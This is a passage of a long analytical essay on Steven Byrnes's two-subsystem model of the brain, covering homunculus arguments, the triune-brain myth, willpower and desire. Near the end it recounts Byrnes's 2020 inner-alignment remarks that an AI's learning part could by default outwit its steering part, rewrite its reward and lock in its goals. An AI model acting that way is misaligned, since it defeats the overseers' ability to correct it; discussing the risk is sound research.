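The claim that the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world depends heavily on where Byrnes draws its boundary. Merker, who looked for what an animal can do without a cortex, described an upper brainstem system that includes the midbrain and some other deep structures. Dividing the brain at the lower edge of the cortex would put the striatum on the deep side. That side could then learn what follows a cue, and by Byrnes's account it would contain the forecast of salt, so it might well have a modest world model.

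Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. If researchers found a rich model of the world beneath the cortex that the animal had learned from scratch, he would move the structure containing it to the Learning Subsystem and keep his premise. An innate model could refute the premise, though, if the genome had built into the hypothalamus or brainstem a way of predicting the results of different actions, as programmers build the rules of chess into a program. The aligned maps in the superior colliculus are a small step in that direction, but the experiments on attack, hunger, escape and salt have revealed nothing that goes much further.

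## The homunculus fallacy

A homunculus, from the Latin for "little man", is a supposed person in the head who has the abilities we are trying to explain. If someone explains sight by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where something looks at it, we still have to explain how that something sees. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* includes a comment by Dennett about a little man who uses the full powers of human vision to watch a little screen. He would need a smaller man watching a smaller screen inside his own head, and so on.

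Calling the hypothalamus an agent puts an agent inside an agent, which may seem to commit the homunculus fallacy, but people use that name for several errors. One is to explain an ability by an inner agent that has the same ability, which starts a regress. Another is to say of a part what makes sense only of the whole person, such as that a voter's right hand supported the mayor. A third, which we can call overattribution, is to credit a part with more understanding or purpose than it has. Examples are thinking that a smoke alarm can tell a house fire from burnt toast, or imagining a "lizard brain" that plans how to get its owner fed.

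Byrnes mainly objects to attributing too much to the Steering Subsystem. He says that it lacks understanding and explicit goals, which we can check only by finding out what its circuits do. He does not argue that an agent in the brainstem would explain nothing, or that the idea makes no sense.

### When an inner agent explains nothing

The philosopher Anthony Kenny named the fallacy in "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971). Balderas Rosas (2014) reports in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that Kenny noted Descartes had already warned readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain, looking at the images from the retina. Yet Descartes also suggested that the soul could look at those images, which leaves unexplained how the soul sees.

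Kenny defined the homunculus fallacy as applying words that belong to human beings to things that are not enough like human beings, which covers much more than little men. He admitted that this is not strictly a fallacy, but thought it led to fallacious arguments, such as concluding that a woman's brain knows where she parked her car because she knows it.

The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist explains some psychological features of people by differences between the two halves of the brain. Critics have accused him of giving an empty explanation of this sort. As *McGilchrist's hemispheric homunculi* describes the charge, he merely reintroduces the same features as causes. McGilchrist denies this. The charge would certainly apply to a theory that explained a person's caution only by saying that her right hemisphere is cautious.

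Treating the hypothalamus as an agent need not be empty in this way. Suppose someone says that a man is shivering because his hypothalamus wants to keep him warm. We can explain how it does that by describing the neurons that respond to cold and their connections to the muscles, without mentioning another agent. Saying that the man can plan his way out of debt because his hypothalamus has planned it for him could lead to a regress, but only if we had no other account of how the hypothalamus plans. If anatomists found the equivalent of a chess program there, they could explain its planning by describing its list of moves and its scoring formula.

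### Homunculi with less to do

The psychologist Fred Attneave made a similar point in his 1961 paper "In Defense of Homunculi". Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes his main claim that the trouble starts only when the homunculus has to "do everything". If the eyes and visual cortex find the edges and shapes in a scene, and the homunculus only chooses what to do about them, it has less to do than the whole person. Attneave allowed a series of nested homunculi, provided that each had some functions that the next one in lacked.

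The regress ends if each homunculus has fewer functions than whatever contains it. If a person's mind has 100 functions, for example, there can be at most 99 nested homunculi before the functions run out. Attneave thought the homunculi must consist of neurons, and that for any behavior at least one neuron must "decide" whether to begin it.

Nizami thinks the scheme fails. He argues that if a homunculus controls two functions but the one inside it controls one of them, then the outer one controls only the other, and the same holds at every layer. He also objects that neurons can't sit inside other neurons. Neither objection seems decisive. Attneave's outer homunculus includes the inner one, so it still does whatever the inner one does, as a company of soldiers advances when its platoons advance. The nesting also doesn't have to be physical. Nizami himself points out that platoons belong to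 companies on paper without standing inside them on the parade ground.

Dennett developed the idea from the way programmers work. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the task among subsystems that evaluate, remember and oversee. These subsystems are homunculi, but each is less clever than the whole, and the programmer divides each into others that are less clever still. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes a passage in which Dennett says that the last ones need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, and can then be "replaced by a machine". The philosopher William Lycan called this approach homuncular functionalism.

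### Recognising a face, down to the chemicals

Lycan illustrated the approach with a made-up system for naming a face, which Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, sets out step by step:

1. A viewpoint locator works out whether the face is in left profile, in right profile or facing forward.
2. An analyzer uses that information to turn the face into a code.
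3. A librarian compares the code with codes in memory and, if one matches, reads the name attached to it.
4. A public relations officer passes the name to a motor routine, which says it aloud.

No member of this team can recognise a face by itself, but the analyzer and the librarian still seem fairly intelligent. Lycan therefore divides the analyzer into a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which writes 0 or 1 for each square. The scanner needs only a light meter and a way to report whether a square is dark. The light meter works because certain chemicals react to light, and nobody would say that the chemicals recognise anything.

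We can replace the librarian too. Suppose the grid has nine squares and the face in front of the system produces the code 010111010. Memory holds two codes:

| Name | Stored code | Squares that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 010111011 | 1 |
| Ben | 110101011 | 3 |

A simple device compares the codes digit by digit and adds 1 whenever two digits differ. Another device picks the name with the smaller total, so the system outputs "Anna". Neither device knows what a face is, or that Anna is a person. With a nine-square grid, the system would confuse most real faces with one another, but a finer grid would need only more comparisons of the same kind.

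Johnson objects that nobody has found physical devices in the brain that correspond to Lycan's team. He also thinks Lycan treats different descriptions of one thing as if they were different things. A gene is a stretch of DNA under another description, not a larger object built out of it. Similarly, "librarian" may describe what many neurons do together without naming any separate part of the brain. This is a good reason not to read the example as anatomy, but the example still shows that an explanation can begin with parts that sound clever and end with parts that have no intelligence at all.

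Dennett later changed his mind about where such explanations end. In 2017 he wrote that neurons play "more enterprising and idiosyncratic roles than the obedient clerks" he had once imagined, and that the truly machine-like parts are smaller things inside them, such as motor proteins. Gessell and De Brigard argue that dividing a person's abilities into simpler and simpler ones leads us to expect neurons that do something very simple, but the best way to predict real neurons may be to treat them as small agents. The two accounts may therefore not fit together, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to match psychological terms to brain cells. This problem doesn't bring back the regress, though, because the proteins inside a neuron are still not agents.

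Byrnes's model divides the mind in much the same way, and his names for the parts sound like job titles. The Thought Assessors only predict signals and the Steering Subsystem only applies fixed rules, so neither needs intelligence. The Thought Generator, which understands the world and comes up with plans, is the part most at risk of explaining intelligence by more intelligence. Byrnes avoids a regress only if he can explain these abilities in terms of learning rules that require no understanding. Part of that explanation is missing, because his account of how the brain tells a workable plan from a fantasy is still incomplete.

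### What makes sense only of the whole animal

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would object to much of this even if every division ended in simple machines. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they describe the error of ascribing to a part of an animal what we can intelligibly ascribe only to the whole animal. They call it the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they credit Kenny with noticing that people make this error about the brain. They trace the underlying principle to Aristotle, who preferred to say that a man pities or learns with his soul rather than that his soul pities or learns.

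They think it makes no sense to say that a brain, rather than the whole animal, thinks, knows or wants anything. They don't object to treating the brain as a mechanism, but even in a mechanism, some activities belong only to the whole, as when a clock keeps time or an aeroplane flies. They also accept that some psychological words apply to parts of an animal, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch.

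Bennett and Hacker argue that words like "think" and "believe" get their meaning partly from the behavior that shows when they apply. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it, we can say she thinks it is there. Her prefrontal cortex can't look under the sofa or seem puzzled when there is no cat. They therefore doubt that any experiment could show that the cortex has the belief.

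They find the error throughout neuroscience:

- The biologist J. Z. Young held that the brain contains knowledge just as books do. Bennett and Hacker reply that we can learn a tree's age from its trunk, but that doesn't mean the tree has recorded its age in a code.
- Hermann von Helmholtz and others described perceptions as hypotheses that the brain infers. For Bennett and Hacker, only a person or other animal perceives.
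- Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They explained some of the patients' odd behavior by saying that one half did not know what the other had seen. Bennett and Hacker accept that the cut and the different functions of the two halves explain part of the behavior, but think that talk of what each half knows adds nothing.

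They also deny that there are maps in the brain. Neurons in the visual cortex correspond in an orderly way to places in the scene, but on their view a map needs a reader who knows its conventions. The same objection would apply to the aligned maps in the superior colliculus, which earlier seemed to be a small step toward a world model. But the colliculus can turn the eyes toward a flash without a reader, because neurons that respond to a flash on the left connect to neurons that turn the eyes left. We can drop the word "map" and still have the same reason to think that the circuit connects an action to its result.

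If Bennett and Hacker are right, the claim that the hypothalamus understands the world is nonsense rather than false, and Byrnes's denial of it would be an odd claim to make about the brain. But their argument is too general, because it would apply equally to the cortex and to a planner in the brainstem, however good its plans were. If scientists found such a planner, they would need some way to say that it represented future outcomes and chose among them.

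Balderas Rosas lists four uses of psychological words that Bennett and Hacker don't count as fallacious: a derivative sense, an analogy or other extension of ordinary use, a different word that sounds the same, and a metaphor. "Explicit goal" can be a technical term of this sort. Once we have defined it, we can ask whether part of a brain has one without suggesting that the part behaves like a girl looking for a cat.

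Dennett agrees that crediting part of a brain with belief in the full sense is a mistake. But he thinks a part can "sort of" believe there is an open door a few feet ahead, much as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answer that brains sort of believe things only in the way that they are sort of oceans, since they have brain waves. They also ask whether a sort-of belief gives part of the brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason. Anyone who uses such language should be able to answer that question in each case.

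### Whether neurons can literally decide

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks both sides give up too much. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, she argues that a part can have exactly the same ability as the whole. A planet rotates, and so do the nuclei of its atoms. Nobody objects that this is nonsense or that it makes rotation impossible to explain. We know what rotation is from tops and ballerinas, and we can use equations to determine when something is rotating, whatever its size. Figdor believes psychology is now developing such equations.

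Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options. Suppose someone has to say whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, evidence builds up noisily toward one answer or the other, and she responds when it reaches a threshold. If the evidence starts out evenly balanced and the thresholds for the two answers are equally far away, then with suitable units

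P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

where a is the distance to each threshold and v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence builds up for the right answer. If a and v are both 1, she is right 88 percent of the time. A more cautious person, with a threshold of 2, is right 98 percent of the time but takes about two and a half times as long. If the picture is blurrier and v falls to 0.5 with the threshold still at 1, accuracy drops to 73 percent and the average response is slower.

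In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies. They trained flies to choose the stronger of two concentrations of an odour. When the concentrations were more alike, evidence built up more slowly and the flies made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Figdor takes this as evidence that the flies make decisions in the same sense as people. She argues in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* that by default we should also take scientists literally when they report that neurons prefer something.

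*Pieces of Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Figdor's 2018 book, explains that she isn't trying to prove that neurons really have preferences. She argues that "prefer" refers to the same thing whether a scientist is talking about a child or a neuron, so the claim that a neuron prefers something could turn out to be true or false. She reaches this view by rejecting the alternatives, which treat such claims as nonsense, as metaphors, or as technical uses that refer to mere patterns of behavior or to some lesser ability. The reviewer thinks she has missed the possibility that an animal might have a real ability that resembles ours but is neither the same ability nor a weaker version of it.

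In another reply, *Why I am not a Literalist*, Drayson (2020) points out that equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of traffic, though traffic is not a liquid. Two things that fit the same model share the pattern in its equations, but may share little else. Psychologists also have other models of human decisions, in which people identify a goal, recall options and choose a strategy for comparing them. Nobody has successfully applied these to fruit flies. Figdor says that such models unfairly take human beings as the standard. Drayson answers that the drift-diffusion model also began as a model of human beings.

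Drayson's reply is more convincing about goals. In the midbrain circuit that makes a mouse run from a shadow, a threat signal also has to pass a threshold, and the neuroscientists who studied it wrote of "escape decisions". If deciding means only reaching a threshold based on evidence, the circuit literally decides. But it can do this without taking into account where the mouse will end up, so it doesn't follow that the circuit has an explicit goal. Figdor gives a good reason not to rule out in advance that parts of the brain have goals, but we would still need evidence that a particular part has them.

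### Restating the sentence as a mechanism

People who know that the brain contains no little men still say things like "the amygdala decided that the dog was dangerous". To tell whether such a sentence is harmless, we can restate it as a mechanism and check whether we have lost a prediction. If we have lost none, the sentence was shorthand. Otherwise, the speaker has credited the amygdala with more than the mechanism can do, and we should find out whether the extra prediction is true.

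The sentence about the amygdala, a region that helps produce fear, might be shorthand for saying that the sight of the dog raised activity there until the man froze and his heart beat faster. But when a person decides that a dog is dangerous, we expect him to reconsider if he learns that it is old and toothless. Someone who expects the same of the amygdala is making a further prediction, which may well be wrong, since people often stay frightened of things they know to be harmless.

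Byrnes uses this kind of language himself. When a rat short of salt sees the lever that used to bring it disgusting salt water, he writes, the Steering Subsystem "says to itself" that the situation is promising and "the valence guess is nonsense!" In mechanical terms, a hardwired rule combines the forecast of salt with the body's need for it, and so overrides the bad guess. This version predicts everything Byrnes wants to explain, including the rat's approach to the lever on the first trial. A system that could recognise nonsense in general might also reject a learned liking for a drink that the animal had discovered to be worthless. Byrnes doesn't predict that, so his sentence is shorthand for the hardwired rule.

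The same method gives different results for other sentences about these circuits:

| Sentence | Restated as a mechanism | Prediction lost |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothalamus wants the body to be warm. | Cold activates neurons that cause shivering. | None in ordinary conditions |
| The hunger neurons want the mouse to press the lever. | Their activity makes food more rewarding for a while. | They would favor this lever over an equally good way to get food. |
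| The hypothalamus is trying to prevent the surgery. | Its circuits respond to the plan's scorecard with a negative valence. | They would oppose the surgery even if the plan scored well. |

If Byrnes's model is right, the extra predictions in the last two rows are false, and relying on them would be overattribution. The method also reveals empty explanations. If someone says that we see a cup because the visual cortex sees it, but can't say anything about how the cortex does so, they have no mechanism to substitute for "sees".

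However, replacing a sentence about what a system "wants" with a description of its mechanism can't show that the system is not an agent. Suppose a woman phones a bakery on Monday to order a cake for Saturday. In principle, we could describe her neuron by neuron and predict her behavior just as well, and she would still want the cake. But a complete description would have to include something that represents Saturday's cake and helps cause Monday's call, while a complete description of a thermostat would include no such representation. The mechanistic description is therefore a good place to look for an explicit goal, if we know the mechanism well enough to write it down. Nobody yet knows most circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that well, so a sentence about what they "want" may be the best description available for now.

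## The picture of two rival agents in one head

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem, which he thinks are more like gears turning together in one machine than two rival agents. His division can sound like a scientific version of the excuse people sometimes make when they break a diet, which is to blame their lizard brain. That excuse divides a person into a primitive agent that wants cake now and a rational one that wants to stay healthy. Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to read his two subsystems this way, with the hypothalamus as the lizard brain.

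### The lizard brain and its relatives

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean gave the picture its best-known form in the 1960s. He thought evolution had built the brain in three layers, one after another. Byrnes summarises them in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series. The reptilian brain is at the bottom and consists of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. The limbic system surrounds it and includes the hypothalamus, amygdala and hippocampus. The neocortex is on top.

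MacLean meant something like three minds. He compares the brain's layers to three connected computers, each with "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity" and its own memory, in a passage quoted in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022). Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* interprets him as saying that every human brain contains three separate consciousnesses. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea in the 1970s. McGill OSS's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* describes the popular version, in which a crocodile, a mouse and a human being fight for control of the body.

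In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins reduces the three layers to two. The neocortex is the "new brain" and everything else is the "old brain". He imagines a conversation in which the old brain is hungry and the neocortex calmly reports two places to find food, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that stop the plan to cross the field. In this story the neocortex is like a map, which can show the way to a place but has no wish to go there.

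Elsewhere in the book, Hawkins says that "we" are the intelligent model in the neocortex, trapped in a body mostly controlled by "an ignorant brute, the old brain". Kirkus Reviews quotes him on people who devote their lives to poetry or astrophysics "in defiance of the old brain's genetic urging".

Byrnes, who credits Hawkins with pushing him toward his own view, points out that Hawkins's two descriptions of the neocortex conflict. If the model in the neocortex has no goals, it can't want a better future or plot against the old brain. Hawkins could reply that the neocortex starts out without goals and learns them. But the old brain's signals would have helped it learn them, so a love of astrophysics would not be a rebellion by a part of the brain that had its own values from the start.

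Some readers find the same two characters in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasts a fast, automatic System 1 with a slow, effortful System 2. Kahneman warned against this, calling the systems fictitious characters and saying that neither is located in any one part of the brain. His systems also don't match Byrnes's division. An adult reads the word "bread" quickly and without effort, as System 1 does, but reading is a learned skill, so it belongs to the Learning Subsystem.

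MacLean, Hawkins and Byrnes don't even agree about which structures are on which side:

| Structure | MacLean | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Old | Steering |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Old | Steering |
| Basal ganglia | Reptilian | Old | Mostly Learning |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | Limbic | Old | Learning |
| Neocortex | Newest layer | New | Learning |

MacLean and Byrnes differ most on the basal ganglia. A habit learned in the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia, would belong to the lizard brain in MacLean's division but to the Learning Subsystem in Byrnes's.

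### The evolutionary case against the lizard brain

Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) criticise psychologists, in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, for still believing that evolution added new brain structures on top of old ones, and that the new structures gave animals new and more complex abilities. Neurobiologists rejected this view long ago, but introductory psychology textbooks continue to teach it.

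The supposed layers are much older than the theory requires. According to Scientific American, the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, so these structures did not begin with reptiles. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (2022) reports that recent work traces the basic connections and layout of the neocortex back to the first vertebrates. Biologists used to think that it developed from a simpler cortex in reptilian ancestors more than 300 million years ago. Font explains in *Reptiles* that living reptiles have the same major brain divisions as other vertebrates. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) lists the triune brain among the myths that therapists should drop, and notes that the corresponding structures differ between reptiles and mammals in size and proportion.

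According to Byrnes, nearly half of a crocodile's brain is telencephalon, the division that contains the cortex in humans. The telencephalon consists mostly of the cortex and striatum or their equivalents. It makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in certain parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs.

The bottom layer, the supposed lizard brain, has also changed a good deal. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* (2023) found groups of cells there that other species lack.

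No vertebrate ancestor lived with only a brainstem and basal ganglia. The idea that one did matters because it seemed to explain how a second agent could have got into the head. If evolution had added the rest of the mammalian brain to such an ancestor's, the ancestor's wants might still be there. Byrnes thinks the first vertebrates already had a simple learning part, steered by a simple hypothalamus and brainstem. Even in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a structure that learns and to another that he compares to the Steering Subsystem.

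The evidence doesn't show that there is only one agent, though, because two parts of the brain that evolved together could still be rivals. Byrnes's division also survives the criticism, although he admits that it looks suspiciously like MacLean's. In an earlier post, *My computational framework for the brain*, he kept one part of the triune theory, ignored the rest, and extended the neocortex's side to include the thalamus, the hippocampus and the lizard's equivalent of a cortex. To decide whether the two sides are rivals, we need to know how a motive arises and what happens when two motives conflict.

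### The hunger striker

Byrnes's main example is a person on hunger strike for freedom. She might say that her desire to eat comes from her innate drives, while her desire to fight for freedom comes from reason, or from her best self. In the rival-agents picture, she is right, because hunger comes from the old part of the brain and the love of freedom comes from the new part.

Byrnes thinks both desires ultimately come from innate drives, as hunger and sleepiness do. Someone who is hungry and sleepy can't eat and nap at the same time, so they will act on one desire over the other, but nobody concludes that they contain a hungry agent and a sleepy agent.

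In his model, each desire also involves both subsystems. The thought of bread and the thought of holding out both arise in the striker's cortex, and both get their valence from the hardwired circuits. The conflict is therefore between two thoughts, not between the two subsystems.

The two sides of a conflict can also be active at different times. Byrnes thinks a single thought involves almost the whole cortex, so a brain has to consider some alternatives one after another. In 2007 the neuroscientists Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had reached a fork in a maze. The activity represented one path and then the other, as if the rat were imagining each in turn. The hunger striker may likewise think of the bread, then of her cause, then of the bread again, with each thought lasting only as long as its valence sustains it.

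But Byrnes asks why she cares about freedom at all, and not about ironing the creases out of dollar bills. If she says that freedom leads to something else, we can ask why she cares about that. The answers must eventually end with something that simply feels good or bad to her, and he thinks such a feeling has to come from an innate drive.

Byrnes is right that her reasons must end somewhere, but they could end in a liking she picked up by accident in childhood rather than in something innate. He therefore needs to show that learning can't produce such a liking without help from innate drives.

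### Whether learning can produce a motive by itself

One of Byrnes's arguments concerns MuZero, an AI program that learned chess, Go and Atari games by seeking reward. If its reward were always zero, he says, it would produce random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. The learning rule of DQN, the simpler game-playing program described earlier, illustrates why. If every reward is zero and every estimate starts at zero, the error is always zero and nothing changes. A random initial preference for some action would fade without reward. If that action's estimate starts at 1, no other estimate is higher, and DQN discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9, one full round of corrections brings the highest estimate down to at most 0.9. The next brings it to at most 0.81, and after twenty rounds it is at most about 0.12.

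This argument is strong for programs that learn only from reward, but a language model learns first by predicting human writing. It can produce a stirring defence of justice without ever having been rewarded for being just. When a reader brought up language models, Byrnes answered that a program trained to reproduce what people write is imitating whole people, including their hardwired circuits. That answer traces the words to somebody's innate drives, but it doesn't show that the learner must have those drives too. A child might therefore pick up some of her values by imitation. Byrnes would presumably say that she needs a drive to imitate people, or to win their approval, before she will go hungry for those values.

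He also points to rodents, in which neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and friendly contact, as well as neurons that trigger attacks. This is good evidence against treating the hypothalamus as the home of selfish urges, but much weaker evidence about freedom or justice. Byrnes himself believes human social instincts differ from those of mice in important ways. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post of his series on how people understand their own minds, he says it is almost impossible to measure anything about the human hypothalamus, because the relevant clusters of neurons are microscopic and packed closely together.

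Byrnes's remaining argument is philosophical. Without the Steering Subsystem, the cortex could learn only to predict its sensory inputs, and so learn what is the case. According to David Hume's principle, statements about what is the case never imply a statement about what ought to be. Byrnes accepts this principle, though he grants that some people don't.

Even if Hume was right, his principle is about logical inference, while Byrnes's claim is about causes. A blow to the head might make someone lose interest in money without giving her any argument against it, and a purely predictive cortex might likewise cause a new desire without deducing one. To rule this out, Byrnes has to rely on his account of how the cortex works, which Hume's principle illustrates but can't support. In that account, only valence makes one thought more attractive than another.

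A better reason to separate understanding from caring is that some people have one without the other. Byrnes, who has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, says such people can correctly answer questions about honor and justice but are not motivated by either. If understanding justice were enough to make someone love it, they should love it too. This fits his view that the motive needs a separate source, although two acquaintances are not much evidence.

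Together these arguments make it likely that the love of freedom depends on innate drives somewhere in its history, but they don't show which ones. Byrnes says that science has not found the full list of human drives, and he suggests that it includes a drive to feel liked or admired. While the list remains incomplete, he can trace any desire to a drive that nobody has identified. So it is hard to use examples like the hunger striker to test either his positive theory or the claim that her love of freedom comes from the cortex alone.

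### Why one side plans further ahead

Byrnes takes seriously one advantage of the rival-agents picture, which is that it offers an explanation of why the hunger striker seems to use foresight for only one of her two desires. She may give away her food, promise her friends that she will hold out, or plan how to keep up her spirits, all of which serve her desire for freedom. Her hunger doesn't seem to lead her to make similar plans to end the strike. If both desires come from simple hardwired circuits, it is unclear why she isn't equally short-sighted in pursuing each.

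Byrnes's answer depends on a distinction between thinking of something and thinking of oneself in relation to it. He writes the second kind of thought as S(X). For someone trying to quit smoking, the thought of a cigarette (X) may have positive valence while the thought "I am someone who is about to smoke", S(X), has negative valence. He gives two examples of what can happen next:

- A cigarette is at the bottom of his father's bag. He takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back. The plan has several steps, but he carries it out so quickly that he never thinks about himself smoking.
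- He considers driving to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke will help him overcome his commitment to quit. This plan works by managing his own future state of mind, so it brings S(X) to mind. That thought is unpleasant, and he drops the plan.

Both desires can use the same intelligent cortex to make plans. But the most powerful plans, such as making promises and removing temptations, require people to think about themselves. Byrnes suggests that thinking about oneself brings up thoughts of how one looks to others, which set off social instincts such as pride. The hunger striker is proud to think of herself holding out and ashamed to think of herself giving in, so only her desire for freedom can make full use of such plans.

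This explanation predicts, as the picture of an old and a new brain does not, that people should plan well for their hunger whenever they are happy to think of themselves as eaters. A proud gourmet may book a table months ahead, save up for the meal and skip lunch on the day. If foresight belonged to an agent with higher ideals, we would not expect people to use so much of it to satisfy an appetite.

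A harder case for Byrnes is a man who is deeply ashamed of his drinking but arranges his whole week around hiding it. Byrnes says skilful planning toward a goal almost always means the self-reflective thought is positive, at least at that moment. But if our only evidence that the thought is positive is that the man is planning, the explanation is circular. We would need independent evidence of how he feels about himself while he plans.

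Willpower seems to give another reason to divide the mind. *The Willpower Paradox* asks how people can want chocolate more than anything else and also want to stop themselves from eating it. If we always do what we most want, self-control seems impossible exactly when we need it. Two agents would solve the problem, because one could want the chocolate while the other restrained the first.

Byrnes explains willpower without a second agent. Someone lying in bed on a cold morning likes the feel of the pillow, but he also likes the thought of himself getting up. To apply willpower is to hold that thought so firmly in mind that the pillow can't push it out. Byrnes proposes that people have an innate dislike of controlling their attention like this, because it blocks stray thoughts that might be useful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the thought of getting up is worth 3 and that holding it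 with strength a costs 4a:

V = 3 − 4a

If the pillow breaks through whenever a is below 0.5, he can succeed with a strength of 0.6, because V is then 0.6 and he keeps the thought. Willpower can still fail on a morning when he finds it harder to concentrate. If the cost is then 8a, even a strength of 0.5 gives V = −1, so he drops the thought and stays in bed.

He never acts against his strongest motive, because attention helps determine which motive is strongest. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* argues from computational models and neuroscience that people never overcome their strongest desire of the moment. If that is right, the paradox goes away and we don't need a second agent to solve it. The innate dislike of controlling attention is still a guess. Byrnes says a suitable signal could exist in the brainstem, but he doesn't think anyone has looked for it.

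### Why some desires feel like oneself

Still, the striker reports that the desire for freedom is *hers* and that hunger is something that happens to her. Byrnes accepts this as an honest report, but he doesn't think she is observing the anatomy of her brain.

In *The Active Self*, Byrnes argues that most people learn to explain their own minds by imagining an inner entity that wants things and makes decisions. When people notice themselves planning persistently toward something, they conclude that this entity wants it. When they act against their plans, for example by scratching an itch they were trying to ignore, they attribute the action to an urge from outside. The striker identifies with her desire for freedom because her planning mostly serves it. This inner entity, the Active Self, is a learned concept in the cortex, much like the concept of a lithium-ion battery, and Byrnes thinks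 nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

He used to call this entity the homunculus, a term he borrowed from Dennett, but changed the name in January 2026 because its connotations seemed wrong to some people. He has also changed his explanation of why people disown some desires. He once thought they did so because it is pleasant to see bad things as outside oneself, but he now thinks they infer what they want from their own planning. The example of a tired person who says "Screw being my best self" and goes to bed supports the newer view, because she regards the decision as her own even though it does nothing for her self-image.

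Moral judgment may also play a part. In five experiments, psychologists found that people tend to believe everyone has a "true self" that calls them to behave virtuously. Someone who admires the strike might therefore attribute the love of freedom to the striker's true self without knowing anything about how she plans. Either way, the feeling that one desire is really hers is poor evidence about which part of her brain it comes from.

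### Surgery on one's own drives

The difference between rival agents and parts of a mechanism is clearest when a person decides to have surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem. The hardwired circuits receive only a scorecard of the plan, and they return a positive valence if the scores are good. Byrnes expects some readers to conclude that the Learning Subsystem has outwitted the Steering Subsystem, and he says those readers still misunderstand.

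To outwit someone is to get around something they are trying to do, often by exploiting what they don't know. If a dog that dislikes pills swallows one hidden in cheese, its owner has outwitted it, because the dog was trying to avoid pills. In Byrnes's model, the hardwired circuits are not trying to stay as they are. Nor does the scorecard give them false information about the surgery, because it has no entry for whether they will survive unchanged, and they would have no use for one. The operation might well interfere with the function natural selection shaped them for, but that is not the same as defeating a goal of theirs.

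If the two subsystems were rivals, the Steering Subsystem should resist a plan more strongly the more the plan threatened it, and the Learning Subsystem would benefit from hiding its intentions. Byrnes's model predicts instead that resistance will depend on the scores. A patient might dread a harmless operation with a large needle and feel calm about a painless one that would permanently change what she enjoys. People already take drugs to reduce their appetite, and we could ask whether they find it harder to swallow such a pill than a vitamin that looks and tastes the same. A rival that understood what the pill was for should make it harder to swallow, so finding no difference would be evidence against such a rival. It would not be evidence against a rival that didn't understand the pill's purpose.

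Byrnes once described the brain in a way closer to the picture he now rejects. In 2020 he discussed it in terms of inner alignment, which in AI safety means a match between what a system's reward function rewards and what the trained system tries to do. He wrote that the neocortex forms explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, that are related to its rewards but not fully determined by them. A reader worried that a much stronger neocortex would find a way to trick the rest of the brain, either to get more reward or to avoid further changes to its goals. Byrnes agreed completely. He said that in an AI built on the same principles, the part like the neocortex would by default become clever enough to undermine the other part, after which its own values would be locked in.

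The danger Byrnes described doesn't depend on there being two agents. A person who alters their own drives may fix their present goals in place, and an AI that rewrote its reward function might do the same. But on his current view, the whole system does this, including the hardwired circuits whose positive scores keep the plan going. A designer looking for a remedy may try to make the weaker side more intelligent if they picture a contest, but will ask why the circuits score such a plan well if they picture parts of one mechanism. In 2020 Byrnes suggested remedies of both kinds: a more intelligent steering part, and motives that would keep the system from wanting to undermine it.

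### Whether a part that needs approval can be an agent

The Learning Subsystem has the world model and plans that the Steering Subsystem lacks. Byrnes still denies that it is an agent because, he says, it can't think any thought unless the Steering Subsystem endorses it.

A thing can be an agent even if it needs something else to function. People are agents, though they can't think for long without a heartbeat. A scientist is an agent even if a committee must approve every project and rejects most of what she proposes.

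But the scientist still wants to do her project after the committee rejects it. A cortex without valence would have no preferences to frustrate, because in Byrnes's model valence makes one thought more attractive than another, rather than permitting the cortex to act on preferences it already has. This is a better argument than the one about endorsement, because it shows that the cortex lacks preferences of its own and not just that it depends on something else.

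However, it works only for the cortex, and the Learning Subsystem also includes the striatum, which produces a learned guess at valence. One reader asked whether all the information that decides which thoughts survive comes from the Learning Subsystem when the Steering Subsystem simply passes that guess along. Byrnes answered that this was basically right, within the limits of his model. So during the half-minute someone spends climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater, the Learning Subsystem may supply the model of the house, the plan and the preference for being warm.

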